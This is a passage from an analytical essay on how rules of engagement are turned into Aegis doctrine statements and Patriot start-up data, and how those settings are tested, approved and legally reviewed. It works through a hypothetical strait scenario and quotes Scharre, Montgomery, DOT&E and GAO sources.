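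*Army of None*, Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, gives an unusually detailed public account of how the statements work. Scharre, who had earlier led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Navy documents confirm the outline of his account. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) calls the "command and decision" element, the computer that runs the statements, the core of the system. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the Navy's combat system manuals, covers a function that lets crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats. The setting names and firing times below come from Scharre and describe practice when the book appeared.

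### What a statement contains

A doctrine statement combines an area, an action and conditions on a track. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) lists the conditions a crew can use. They cover the track's position (range, bearing, altitude and map coordinates), movement (course, speed, whether it is inbound, and its closest approach), identity, IFF reply and category (air, surface or subsurface). The list comes from a 1987 article by John Gersh, so newer versions of Aegis may offer more.

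The list has no category for missiles, so a crew writing a statement meant only for missiles has to define them by speed, altitude and course. It also has no condition for hostile intent or an unanswered warning, so a statement can reflect these only if someone took them into account when assigning the identity label.

Every condition also depends on the quality of the track. Bath (2020) explains in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory article, that a combat system has to merge many sources of sensor data into one usable picture. If it wrongly merges two aircraft into one track, a statement could check the altitude of one and the identity of the other as if they belonged to the same aircraft.

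### The four settings

The action in a statement is one of three degrees of automation. When no statement is active, the crew works in manual, a fourth setting. The settings differ in how much of the firing solution (the calculations needed to get a missile to its target) the computer prepares and in what happens if nobody acts.

| Setting | What the system does | What a person must do | If nobody acts |
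|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track and carries out orders | Choose the target, work through the firing solution and fire | No shot |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Complete the rest, decide and fire | No shot |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire | No shot |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Nothing, unless the shot should be stopped | The missile launches |

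The names are misleading, because Auto SM sounds fully automatic but still needs a person to fire the weapon. Under the first three settings, an officer can still wait, as the word "may" allows. Under Auto-Special, an officer who wants to wait has to notice the engagement and stop it.

A ship can use different settings for different threats. In Scharre's example, one statement uses Auto SM against aircraft and another uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may leave less time to respond. Whether an Aegis ship is "in automatic mode" therefore depends on which tracks are meant.

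### The strait rule as a doctrine statement

The invented rule for the warship in the strait permits it, after a warning, to engage an aircraft that closes on it and shows hostile intent. In plain language, a statement for that rule might read:

**Statement A (aircraft).** If an air track
- has the label "hostile",
- is within 20 nautical miles of the ship and outside the airliner route, and
- will pass within 3 nautical miles of the ship on its present course,

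then use Auto SM.

Statement A omits intent and the warning because the crew's practice is to label an aircraft hostile only after an officer has judged its intent and it has failed to respond to a warning. This leaves the judgment with a person, but the statement is correct only while everyone follows the practice. If the automatic identification software or another ship supplied the label, the track would satisfy Statement A without any warning.

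The officers also worry about missiles, which could arrive before anyone has labeled them. They add another statement:

**Statement B (missiles).** If an air track
- does not have the label "friend",
- is within 12 nautical miles of the ship,
- is below 2,000 feet and faster than 200 knots, and
- will pass within 1 nautical mile of the ship on its present course,

then use Auto-Special.

They set the minimum speed low to catch slow attack drones, and the altitude limit high to allow for errors in measured height. An officer reading Statement B alone could easily approve it, because a low, fast object heading straight for the ship sounds like a missile. The table shows what happens when both statements are active.

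| Track | Meets A | Meets B | Result | What the rules intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner at 30,000 feet, passing 6 miles away | No | No | No shot | No shot |
| Unidentified missile at 30 feet and 550 knots | No | Yes | System fires | Fire in self-defense |
| Hostile fighter at 10,000 feet, heading for the ship | Yes | No | Officer decides | Officer decides |
| Unidentified patrol plane at 1,500 feet and 240 knots, coming to look at the ship | No | Yes | System fires | Warn it, then an officer decides |
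| Hostile fighter at 1,500 feet and 450 knots, heading for the ship | Yes | Yes | Depends on which statement prevails | Officer decides |

Suppose the crew radios a warning to the patrol plane at 13 miles and gives it 30 seconds to turn. The plane crosses the 12-mile line after 15 seconds, and the system fires before the time is up. Statement A was supposed to govern aircraft, but it does not protect this one, because a statement has no effect on a track that does not meet its conditions.

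The low-flying fighter meets both statements, so the outcome depends on how the software resolves the conflict. If the more automatic setting prevails, the officer can hold fire for only the 64 seconds the fighter takes to fly from 20 miles to 12, and then the system fires. If the less automatic setting prevails, the officer still decides whether to fire on the fighter, but the defense against missiles gets worse. When an operator correctly labels an incoming missile "hostile", the missile also meets Statement A, so the system waits for someone to act. At 550 knots, a missile 12 miles away arrives in 79 seconds.

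Each obvious fix would stop the system from firing automatically at some real threats. Raising the minimum speed to 500 knots would spare both aircraft but leave slow drones to the crew. Lowering the altitude limit to 200 feet would also spare them but miss a missile that dives from higher up. If Statement B required a hostile label, the system could no longer respond to a missile that nobody had labeled. The officers have to decide which failure they would accept, and the original rule offers little guidance.

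The number of pairs to check for overlap grows quickly, from 45 with ten statements to 190 with twenty. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that much of their distrust of the system came from not understanding how the statements interact and from the radar's tendency to miss real objects or report false ones.

### Packages for quiet days and for raids

A captain can activate statements one at a time, in packages, or all at once with a single button. Ten statements that officers can switch on and off separately have 1,024 possible combinations, far more than a crew could examine. Grouping them into a few fixed packages leaves a manageable number. The ship's doctrine review board starts work on the packages months before deployment, and Galluch told Scharre that a prepared package takes seconds to bring up.

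Crews normally divide the statements into non-saturation and saturation sets. Non-saturation statements apply when the crew has time to evaluate each possible threat carefully. Saturation statements apply when more threats are inbound than the operators can handle, which is the main use for Auto-Special. Galluch considered manual control good enough for one or two missiles, but the watch is only ten or twelve people, who might also be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats when missiles arrive from several directions.

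A better fix for the strait would be for the officers to put Statement B under Auto SM in the non-saturation set and under Auto-Special in the saturation set. On a quiet day, the patrol plane would then get its warning, and an officer would decide whether to fire.

During a raid, the patrol plane would again be in danger, even though its behavior had not changed. The captain would have pressed the saturation button because of the number of missiles, but the button changes how the system treats every track that meets the statements. Rules of engagement describe what makes a target lawful but seldom specify how busy a crew must be before a machine may make that decision. The captain would have to set that threshold when choosing the package, and the patrol plane's pilot would have no way of knowing that the captain had done so.

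### The fire inhibit switch

The fire inhibit switch is a physical control that can stop the statements from firing a weapon. Inserting its key turns on a red light, and turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. While the light is red or the key is out, no voltage can reach a missile to ignite it, whatever command the software sends. Crews use the switch to test their statements safely when they arrive in a theater.

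Galluch had a team of sailors demonstrate all four settings for Scharre in a simulator. In manual, a simulated track appeared and three sailors worked through the firing solution, reporting each step. The tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center, turned the key to green, and a sailor pressed the button. This took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. The team then fired in Auto SM, for which Scharre gives no time. Finally, they activated Auto-Special with the key still at red. When the next track appeared, Galluch ordered the key to green, and the missiles launched within a handful of heartbeats, by Scharre's count.

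The officer turned the key back to red after the launch. In a final run, the sailors let the system fire and then ordered the missile to self-destruct, which it did a few seconds later. Scharre had expected the crew to sit back and watch. He concluded that they did not trust the automation and were right not to.

The demonstration involved one track at a time, and the sailors knew it was coming, so turning the key in effect approved a particular shot. In a raid, turning the key would let the system fire at every track that met an active Auto-Special statement, including any the officer had not looked at. The crew could still abort a missile in flight, but only if someone recognized the mistake in time.

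How much the faster settings help depends on when the ship first detects the missile. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying at 30 feet from a radar 50 feet above the water until it is about 15 nautical miles away. At 550 knots, the missile would then reach the ship in 98 seconds. A crew working in manual could probably fire in time, though the interceptor also needs time to fly. At three times the speed of sound, the missile would arrive in about 27 seconds. Manual would be too slow, Semi-Auto would use up most or all of that time, and a crew that still had to activate Auto-Special and turn the key would lose much-needed seconds.

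Galluch was comfortable sailing the Persian Gulf for months with no statements active, as long as he had a tested set ready. That works if the crew gets enough warning before an attack. Montgomery opens with a fictional case in which missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit an American destroyer in the South China Sea less than five seconds after the alarm. The destroyer's key was off, and the system needed an operator's permission to engage. Montgomery argues that such human checks become more dangerous as missiles get faster, while Scharre credits the same careful habits with helping to prevent another disaster like the Vincennes.

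These views are compatible. The habits protect airliners and patrol planes every day and endanger the ship mainly in a surprise attack, a risk that a captain accepts by sailing with the key off.

### Patriot's modes and numbered tables

In the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, Patriot crews choose between two engagement modes and have no equivalent of the doctrine statement. In semiautomatic mode, the system recommends an order of fire and an operator must engage each target. In automatic mode, the system engages eligible targets itself while the operators mostly monitor it, though they can still intervene or fire at other targets. The Army preferred automatic mode because it expected future fighting to be intense.

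Automatic mode resembles Auto-Special, but the crew selects it for the whole battery instead of for one kind of threat. The unit can still vary the firing restrictions by area. For example, it can draw a weapons hold zone over the place where friendly aircraft refuel, inside a sector that is otherwise weapons tight.

The unit influences the system mostly through data that operators enter at start-up. They fill in numbered tables, which the manual calls tabs, on the console.

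| Tab | What the operators enter |
|---|---|
| 10 | How long a target must stay on the display before automatic fire, from 0 to 30 seconds |
| 55 | Limits of the radar's search sector |
| 70 | Location, size and priority of each defended asset |
| 71 | Flight corridors, identification zones and weapons control zones |
| 78 | Launch limits, including a missile cutoff tied to the importance of the threatened asset |
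| 79 | Identification mode, set of point values, and whether jamming or a sudden appearance counts as a hostile sign |

The battalion normally enters the data its batteries share and sends it to them by data link. Each battery adds facts about its own site, such as the radar's position and alignment. If the battalion's computer is not running, the battery's operators type in the shared data themselves and coordinate by voice, which can introduce copying errors. The battalion can later retrieve each battery's data to check it.

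The number in tab 10 sets the minimum time, in seconds, that an operator has to review a target before the system fires in automatic mode, so it largely determines whether human supervision is meaningful. At 0, the system does not have to allow any time for review. The manual also requires the system to fire in time to protect a threatened asset. If the setting is 30 and only 20 seconds remain to protect the asset, the system cannot meet both requirements, and the manual does not rank them.

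Changing the mode can also stop the software from enforcing a limit, even if no one edits a table. In automatic mode, the software applies the missile cutoff in tab 78. In semiautomatic mode, the battalion's operator has to remember the cutoff and apply it by hand. A commander who switched to semiautomatic to be cautious would make that restriction depend on the operator's memory.

Patriot's launchers also have keys, but these protect the people beside the launcher. A launcher's crew turns a key-type switch to hand control to the battery's engagement station, then has one minute to get at least 90 meters away. Once the crew has left, the key is of little use for stopping a particular shot.

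### Whose intent the settings capture

Scharre concludes broadly that Aegis automation captures the intent of the ship's captain, while Patriot automation, as of 2003, embodied the intent of its designers and testers, which the crew might not fully understand. On an Aegis ship, only the captain, or a tactical action officer with the captain's written delegation, can activate doctrine. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of the destroyer Ramage, whereas the officer who made the decision in the first Patriot friendly-fire shootdown of 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant.

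The 1987 Patriot manual supports much of the contrast. Engineers fixed the point values for identification, the method of ordering targets, and the checks before launch. Just before firing, the software sends a last IFF query. A valid encrypted reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in Mode 3, which airliners use, puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, the software skips the check and continues the engagement. The battalion did not write that default, and an operator unaware of it could overestimate how well the system protects friendly aircraft.

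But the manual shows that the settings reflected the intent of battalion staff as well as that of the designers. The staff chose the assets, zones and hostile signs, and decided how long an operator would have to intervene. A rule of engagement that closed an area to fire, or a commander's decision to protect a port ahead of a depot, could therefore reach the software within hours. Scharre describes the rules behind Patriot's modes as written years beforehand, which is true of the program's logic but not of the data the battalion entered each time it set up. The Patriots of 2003 ran later software, so the balance between designers and staff may have shifted by then.

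Aegis depends on its designers too. A crew can write its own statements, but only from the conditions the software offers, and the software also determines what happens when statements overlap. If operators do not understand those interactions, as Montgomery found, the captain may approve a set of statements with unintended effects. Aegis therefore differs from Patriot in degree. A Patriot unit supplies values for rules that engineers wrote, while an Aegis crew also writes some of the rules.

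Differences in mission and tradition, rather than software, may also explain some of the contrast. Montgomery points out that Patriot crews in 2003 were at war, defending a limited area against a known type of threat. Aegis ships face many kinds of threat, often in peacetime, when a mistaken shot could start a conflict. The Navy also has a long tradition of holding the captain responsible for everything the ship does. After the third friendly-fire incident in 2003, Patriot crews had orders to stay out of the fully automatic modes, which returned the final decision to people without changing the designers' rules.

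A new doctrine statement written by a ship's crew has had far fewer users to find its faults than a rule built into every Patriot battery. But a bad statement endangers aircraft near one ship, while an error in Patriot's shared software can appear wherever the Army deploys it.

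## Testing settings before they go live

Crews and engineers can find many faulty settings before anyone is in danger. Public documents describe parts of this work but don't set out one standard procedure. The parts do have a natural order. Officers first compare the settings with the rule, check them against one another and run them in simulation. Ordinary crews then use the system in an operational test, and finally a ship's crew tests its doctrine statements against local traffic with the weapons disabled. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), no single method can produce enough evidence.

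### Reading each condition against the rule

In a desk review, the reviewer first looks for the condition that carries out each phrase of the rule. In Statement A, which covers aircraft in the strait, no condition carries out "hostile intent" or "after a warning", so the ship's crew has to show that its labeling practice covers both. The reviewer then asks where each condition came from. The 200-knot minimum speed in Statement B isn't in the rule. The officers chose it to catch slow drones, and a reviewer who learns this can ask what else flies low at that speed. Patrol planes do, so a careful reviewer could find Statement B's worst fault without a computer.

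A checklist helps a reviewer remember what to ask. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) compiled one for the US Navy in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*. They drew 4,641 concerns about autonomous systems from almost 200 documents, including military targeting doctrine and papers by campaigners against autonomous weapons. They then removed duplicates and any concerns that did not arise from autonomy, were not about law or ethics, or could not be measured, tested or acted on. That left 565 "risk elements", which are worded as questions and sorted into 13 groups. A commander can use the questions as a checklist before an operation, and an engineer can reword them as "shall statements", which are contract requirements that a system either meets or fails.

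Careless rewording could turn a question about whether an aircraft has received a warning into a requirement never to fire without one, which would again leave out self-defense.

Stumborg and colleagues did not rank the 565 questions, because a question's importance depends on the operation. They also found that how often a concern came up was a poor guide to its importance. The ability to recognize a surrender, for example, appeared in only two of the documents. Someone therefore has to choose the questions that matter for a given ship or battery, and the review will be incomplete if they choose badly.

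### Checking the statements against one another

Galluch told Scharre that crews look at how their statements overlap and whether the combined effect is the defense they expect. For a small set, they could do this completely. Statements A and B depend on six properties of a track:

- its label (friend, hostile or anything else)
- its range (under 12 miles, 12 to 20, or over 20)
- its closest approach (under 1 mile, 1 to 3, or over 3)
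- its altitude (below 2,000 feet or not)
- its speed (over 200 knots or not)
- its position (inside the airliner route or outside)

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 kinds of track, and every track the ship could meet belongs to one of them.

| Statements the track meets | Kinds of track | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 15 | An officer decides, as intended |
| B only | 3 | Two of the three are inside the airliner route |
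| Both | 1 | The low-flying hostile fighter, for which the settings conflict |
| Neither | 197 | Mostly harmless traffic, but also an unlabeled missile diving from 5,000 feet |

The second row shows a new fault. Unlike Statement A, Statement B does not exclude the airliner route. An airliner climbing out of a coastal airport at 210 knots could point at the ship for a few seconds as it turns, and if nobody has labeled it yet, the system could fire on it.

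The last row is harder to review, because most of the 197 silences are correct. An officer has to pick out the few that leave the ship undefended and decide whether the crew could deal with those tracks by hand. With larger sets of statements, a computer could still sort the tracks in moments, but the list would soon be too long for a review board to read. If ten statements each used their own limits for range, closest approach, altitude and speed, there would be up to 11 bands for each property and about 88,000 kinds of track.

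This check also assumes that every measurement is right. If the radar's height readings can be 300 feet too low, an aircraft at 2,200 feet can meet a condition meant for tracks below 2,000. Testers therefore need to try values at and near each limit. They also need to run these tests on the real software, because it determines what happens when two statements conflict.

### Simulated traffic

Simulation tests how the settings work as events unfold. A simulated flight in the strait would show the patrol plane crossing the 12-mile line 15 seconds into a 30-second warning, which a list of 216 static cases would miss. The simulated traffic has to include attackers as well as harmless but unusual flights, such as an airliner detouring around a storm or an allied aircraft whose transponder has failed.

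Computing power does little to limit how many situations can be tested in simulation. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions, and simulators that run faster than real time can examine trillions of scenarios. It is harder to establish whether the simulated radar and aircraft behave like real ones.

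Testers have sometimes relied on simulators before anyone had settled that question. An Army *Test and Evaluation Plan* for the PAC-3 Configuration-2 upgrade to Patriot (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) relied on a flight simulator that the Army had used in tests since the early 1980s but never formally validated. The testers intended to accredit it just before the trials that counted. The Navy is in a similar position with Baseline 10, the newest version of Aegis. It took delivery of the first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023, but doesn't expect to accredit the simulation for assessing Baseline 10 until fiscal 2028, according to *Aegis Modernization Program* by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing.

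### Operational tests

In an operational test, ordinary crews use the system in conditions as close to combat as safety and cost allow. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires such realism for autonomous weapons. Under the 1996 Patriot test plan, for example, operators had to implement airspace measures, ROE, identification rules and IFF tables themselves, so the test included part of the work of translating ROE into settings. The testers also varied the weapons control status (hold, tight and free), the identification mode (manual and automatic) and the engagement mode (semiautomatic and automatic), which gives 12 possible combinations.

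The live flights were much better suited to finding missed enemy aircraft than wrongly engaged friendly ones. The plan listed 188 hostile aircraft and 28 friendly ones, or two to three friendly aircraft for each of the 12 combinations, and had no separate category for civilian aircraft. In Iraq seven years later, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1, according to a review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The test scenario covered a single day, three days into a larger conflict, when an enemy air force might still be flying in strength. It did not cover a later stage, when most traffic would be friendly.

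Ash and colleagues planned each test day from a script. Testers sent prepared messages at set times and laid out the flight paths so the batteries would have a clear view of the aircraft. Safety rules excluded live flights at night, and aviation rules limited jamming. A script makes results easier to compare, but it removes some of the surprises that an operational test should reveal. In the simulator, each crew would see the same scenario at least twice, so a crew could do well the second time partly because it remembered the scenario.

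Scripted exercises can mislead a whole force about how good it is. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of Patriot after 2003, told Scharre that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment". The Army judged commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, which gave them a reason to keep the training easy. Hawley thought Aegis crews were better off because they use their system every day at sea and see how well they perform.

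The Navy's exercises have also lacked realism, which Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* attributes partly to the targets. Almost all of the several hundred target missiles the Navy fired each year were subsonic, although rival navies commonly had supersonic missiles. Units on the US East Coast reportedly went almost 13 years without shooting down a supersonic target. Testers can learn little from such exercises about whether a doctrine statement that leaves the crew time to decide when a missile is slow would still do so when it is fast.

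Even a realistic test helps only if someone acts on the result. Patriot's encrypted IFF performed very poorly in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board noted that the weakness had already appeared in many training exercises. The board remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Recent American reports suggest that operational testing is falling behind. In March 2025, the Navy tested an updated Aegis on the cruiser Chosin, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard the ship shortened the test. Tracking exercises still exposed problems in Aegis and in the network that lets ships share radar data. DOT&E concluded that it had too little data to determine the operational effectiveness of Baseline 10 or of the Baseline 9 series as a whole, though it did assess one Baseline 9 variant in a classified report. A captain may therefore have to write statements for software before testers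 have finished measuring how it behaves in combat conditions.

DOT&E's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by the following January, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. GAO also reports that the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. According to the report, DOT&E staff feared that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Some of the removed programs had ended or merged, and the office had decided that others no longer needed its attention, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). But the office also lost expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for settings because a Patriot unit can choose to count jamming as a hostile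 sign.

The people who will use the settings may also be missing from the tests. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that Navy policy does not ensure that warfighting organizations consistently take part in testing new ships.

### Local traffic with the weapons disabled

When an Aegis ship arrives in a theater, its crew first activates the statements with the fire inhibit switch off, to see whether anything in the area would make the system fire in peacetime. This is the first test on traffic that nobody selected. It can reveal an airliner route that has moved since the planners mapped it, or a coast guard plane that inspects every passing warship. A single visit from the patrol plane would expose the fault in Statement B.

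However, a ship with no statements would also pass. The test can show that the settings would fire at the wrong aircraft, but it can't show whether they would fire at an incoming missile, because none arrives during the test. Peacetime traffic also differs from wartime traffic. Once fighting starts, airlines may stop flying through the area, and allied military aircraft may come and go at all hours, some of them damaged and flying low and fast.

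Local temperature, humidity and wind also affect how radar energy travels. Across 20 Navy live-fire exercises, these factors changed the range at which the radar began to track a target by as much as a factor of three or four. They can also produce false contacts or make a target appear to change direction, which could make a passing aircraft meet a condition on closest approach. A doctrine statement that isn't triggered in one week's weather could therefore be triggered in the next.

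The Navy learned the limits of its testing in October 2016, when American warships came under missile fire in the Red Sea. Until then, its best knowledge of how the environment affects its combat systems had come from simulations and from live firings off Virginia and Southern California, where conditions are easier. Afterward, the Navy updated its Aegis and radar doctrines to account for effects it had never observed during a real engagement. Filipoff asks what else the Navy does not know about the other seas where its ships operate.

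### How little a clean result proves

Suppose a system meets 10,000 friendly and civilian test tracks and wrongly engages none of them. If the true rate of wrong engagements is p per track, and the tracks are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The chance falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 percent of such tests would have produced an error. The test cannot rule out any rate from zero up to that bound.

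Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. At the upper bound, a system that had passed this test would wrongly engage about 12 of them on average. The same calculation works for other tests.

| Friendly and civilian test tracks, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong engagements that rate allows in 41,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (the live friendly aircraft in the 1996 Patriot plan) | 10% | About 4,200 |
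| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 120 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 12 |
| 123,000 | 0.0024% | About 1 |

These figures count each sortie as one exposure, which is probably too few. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units were in the theater and could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A failure too rare to appear in any test could still happen in that many encounters.

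The Patriot record shows how easily a system that shoots down friendly aircraft can pass a test. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000. A system with that error rate would get through a 10,000-track test without a mistake about 61 percent of the time. If the sorties involved two million encounters, the error rate was one in a million per encounter, and a system with that rate would pass the same test 99 percent of the time.

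The calculation also assumes that test traffic resembles wartime traffic. Suppose the 10,000 tracks include only ten low-flying patrol planes. Ten correct results leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the rate of wrong engagements for that kind of aircraft, so if 400 such flights took place in a war, the test results would be consistent with as many as about 100 wrong engagements. Repeating similar flights adds little. If testers produced the 10,000 tracks by making 100 small variations on each of 100 flights, and all the variations of a flight succeed or fail together, they have in effect tested only 100 cases, and the upper bound is about 3 percent.

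### Combinations of settings

A clean test result applies only to the settings active during the test. If officers can switch n statements on and off separately, there are 2^n possible configurations. With 20 statements, that is 1,048,576 configurations, and testing one a minute would take about two years. Testing each configuration on 10,000 tracks would mean processing more than 10 billion tracks.

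Combinatorial testing reduces the work by assuming that most faults involve only a few settings at once. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, includes it among its methods. Testers try every pair of statements with both on, both off, and each on without the other. Each configuration tests many pairs at once, so six configurations are enough for ten statements and eight for twenty. This would find the conflict between Statements A and B, but it could miss a fault that appears only when three particular statements are on together.

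Fixed packages limit the problem more directly, because a ship that uses only four packages, one at a time, has four configurations to test. But Aegis also lets a captain activate statements one by one. If the captain could add any one of ten spare statements to any of the four packages, there would be 40 more possible configurations, and the crew would probably be trying most of them for the first time in a crisis.

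Any change to a statement, a zone or the software also creates a new configuration, to which earlier clean results no longer fully apply. The Navy plans six successive versions within a single Aegis build, so crews can face a new configuration even if they never edit a statement. Retesting from scratch each time would be slow. Differential testing, another method in the manual, saves effort by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

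If the officers in the strait raised Statement B's minimum speed from 200 to 300 knots, they could replay their recorded tracks under both settings and review only the tracks whose results changed. Statement B would no longer apply to the patrol plane at 240 knots, as intended, but it would also no longer apply to a simulated attack drone at 220 knots. If any track newly triggered a shot, something else must have changed, because raising the minimum speed cannot make the statement apply to any new tracks.

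If officers keep adjusting a limit until replaying their recorded traffic produces no wrong shots, they cannot use the same recordings to prove that the limit is safe. The Department of Defense requires an independent set of test data for AI models, which testers do not share with the developers. A ship's crew could similarly set aside a week of recorded traffic and replay it only after the officers have chosen the limit.

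## Approving the settings and changing them in a theater

Settings that test well still need approval, and someone has to switch them on. In US forces, different people often do these two jobs, and most of them see only their own part of the system.

| Settings | Who writes them | Who approves them | Who puts them into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program logic | Engineers at the manufacturer and the service | The program office, plus senior Pentagon officials for some weapons | Technicians who install the software |
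| Identification criteria and zones | The area air defense commander's staff | That commander, within a plan the joint force commander approves | Each ship and battalion |
| Patriot start-up data | The battalion's operations staff | The battalion commander | Operators at the battalion and its batteries |
| Aegis doctrine statements | The ship's doctrine review board | The ship's captain | The captain, or the tactical action officer with written authority |

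The program office, the part of a service that buys and maintains a weapon, decides which version of the software goes to the troops, so it also controls defaults that a crew may never learn about. Where that software includes commercial AI, the vendor could in principle change it too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a vendor from quietly replacing a classifier, but the battery using the classifier might still not hear about an approved replacement.

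The area air defense commander, usually the senior air officer in the theater, sets the identification criteria that every unit should share. The commander issues a plan, but the units turn it into data. A Patriot battalion's operations staff can copy a corridor's coordinates directly from the plan. Other entries leave the staff more discretion. If the plan requires operators to "review" automatic engagements, someone in the battalion must decide whether that means 5 or 25 seconds on the display.

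On an Aegis ship, the doctrine review board consists of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on the system. As Galluch described it, the board considers the ship's expected missions, intelligence assessments and information about the region, then recommends statements and packages to the captain. Once the captain approves a package, it is available for use, but activating it requires a separate decision, perhaps months later.

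If the captain delegates that second decision to the tactical action officer, the wording of the written order matters as much as the statements do. An order to "activate the saturation package if more than six missiles are inbound" gives the officer a test to apply, while "activate it if necessary" also leaves the officer to judge when it is needed. The arrangement makes it very clear who is responsible, but everyone on the board works for the captain, so a captain who is confident and wrong may meet little resistance.

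### Where the lawyer comes in

Military lawyers at headquarters review the weapon, often years before anyone uses it, and others in the theater help draft the ROE and advise commanders on them. The settings may get no legal review. Galluch's description of the doctrine review board includes no lawyer, and a destroyer does not normally carry one; the nearest is usually on the strike group's staff. One lawyer can therefore approve the rule and another the weapon without either ever seeing Statement B, under which the system fires automatically at low, fast tracks that nobody has labeled friendly.

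The word "doctrine" has two meanings, which may hide this gap. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires the services to review "doctrine" periodically so that commanders and operators understand what a system can do. There the word has its ordinary military meaning of written guidance on how to fight, but an Aegis officer could reasonably take it to mean the if-then statements in the computer.

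A captain could send the statements to the strike group's lawyer. The lawyer would learn more from a list of what the statements do to particular aircraft than from a list of altitudes and speeds. A lawyer doesn't need to understand radar to ask why the system fires at a patrol plane 15 seconds into a 30-second warning. The main objection is that a lawyer can't read statements while missiles are inbound, which is a good reason to review the packages before the ship deploys, when the board is writing them anyway.

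### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify who should carry out this review or how, and states don't have to publish the results.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires them for buying or modifying autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ...".

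The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. So under the directive, a captain who activates an Auto-Special statement against all low, fast tracks has not selected the targets, and the weapon is autonomous even though the captain may well have formed a clear intent beforehand.

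Some autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the usual legal and technical ones. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve them before formal development. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve them again before fielding, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of these waivers. Waivers may have been rare, since the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review as of 2019, according to Breaking Defense.

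Aegis and Patriot appear to avoid it through an exemption for local defense. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships or staffed bases from attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle. The targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, lists aircraft as an example, so the patrol plane in the strait presumably counts as materiel even though it has a crew.

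Scharre points out that the 2023 edition also lets the services put a supervised system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Such a vessel has no captain aboard, and the directive does not name an officer to approve and activate the statements in the captain's place.

This edition may soon be replaced. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest. On June 5, the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. No new edition appears to have been published by early December.

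### Whether a new setting makes a new weapon

If changing a setting changes the weapon, the change may need a legal review. Otherwise, the change is a way of using the weapon, and the ROE and the commander's judgment govern it.

The case for treating a change of settings as use of the weapon is largely practical. Reviewers approved Aegis knowing that captains would write statements for it, much as they would approve a rifle knowing that soldiers would adjust its sights. If every new zone or speed limit needed a legal review, ships could not respond to new threats in time. The directive seems to allow such changes without a new review once a weapon has passed the senior review. The weapon needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

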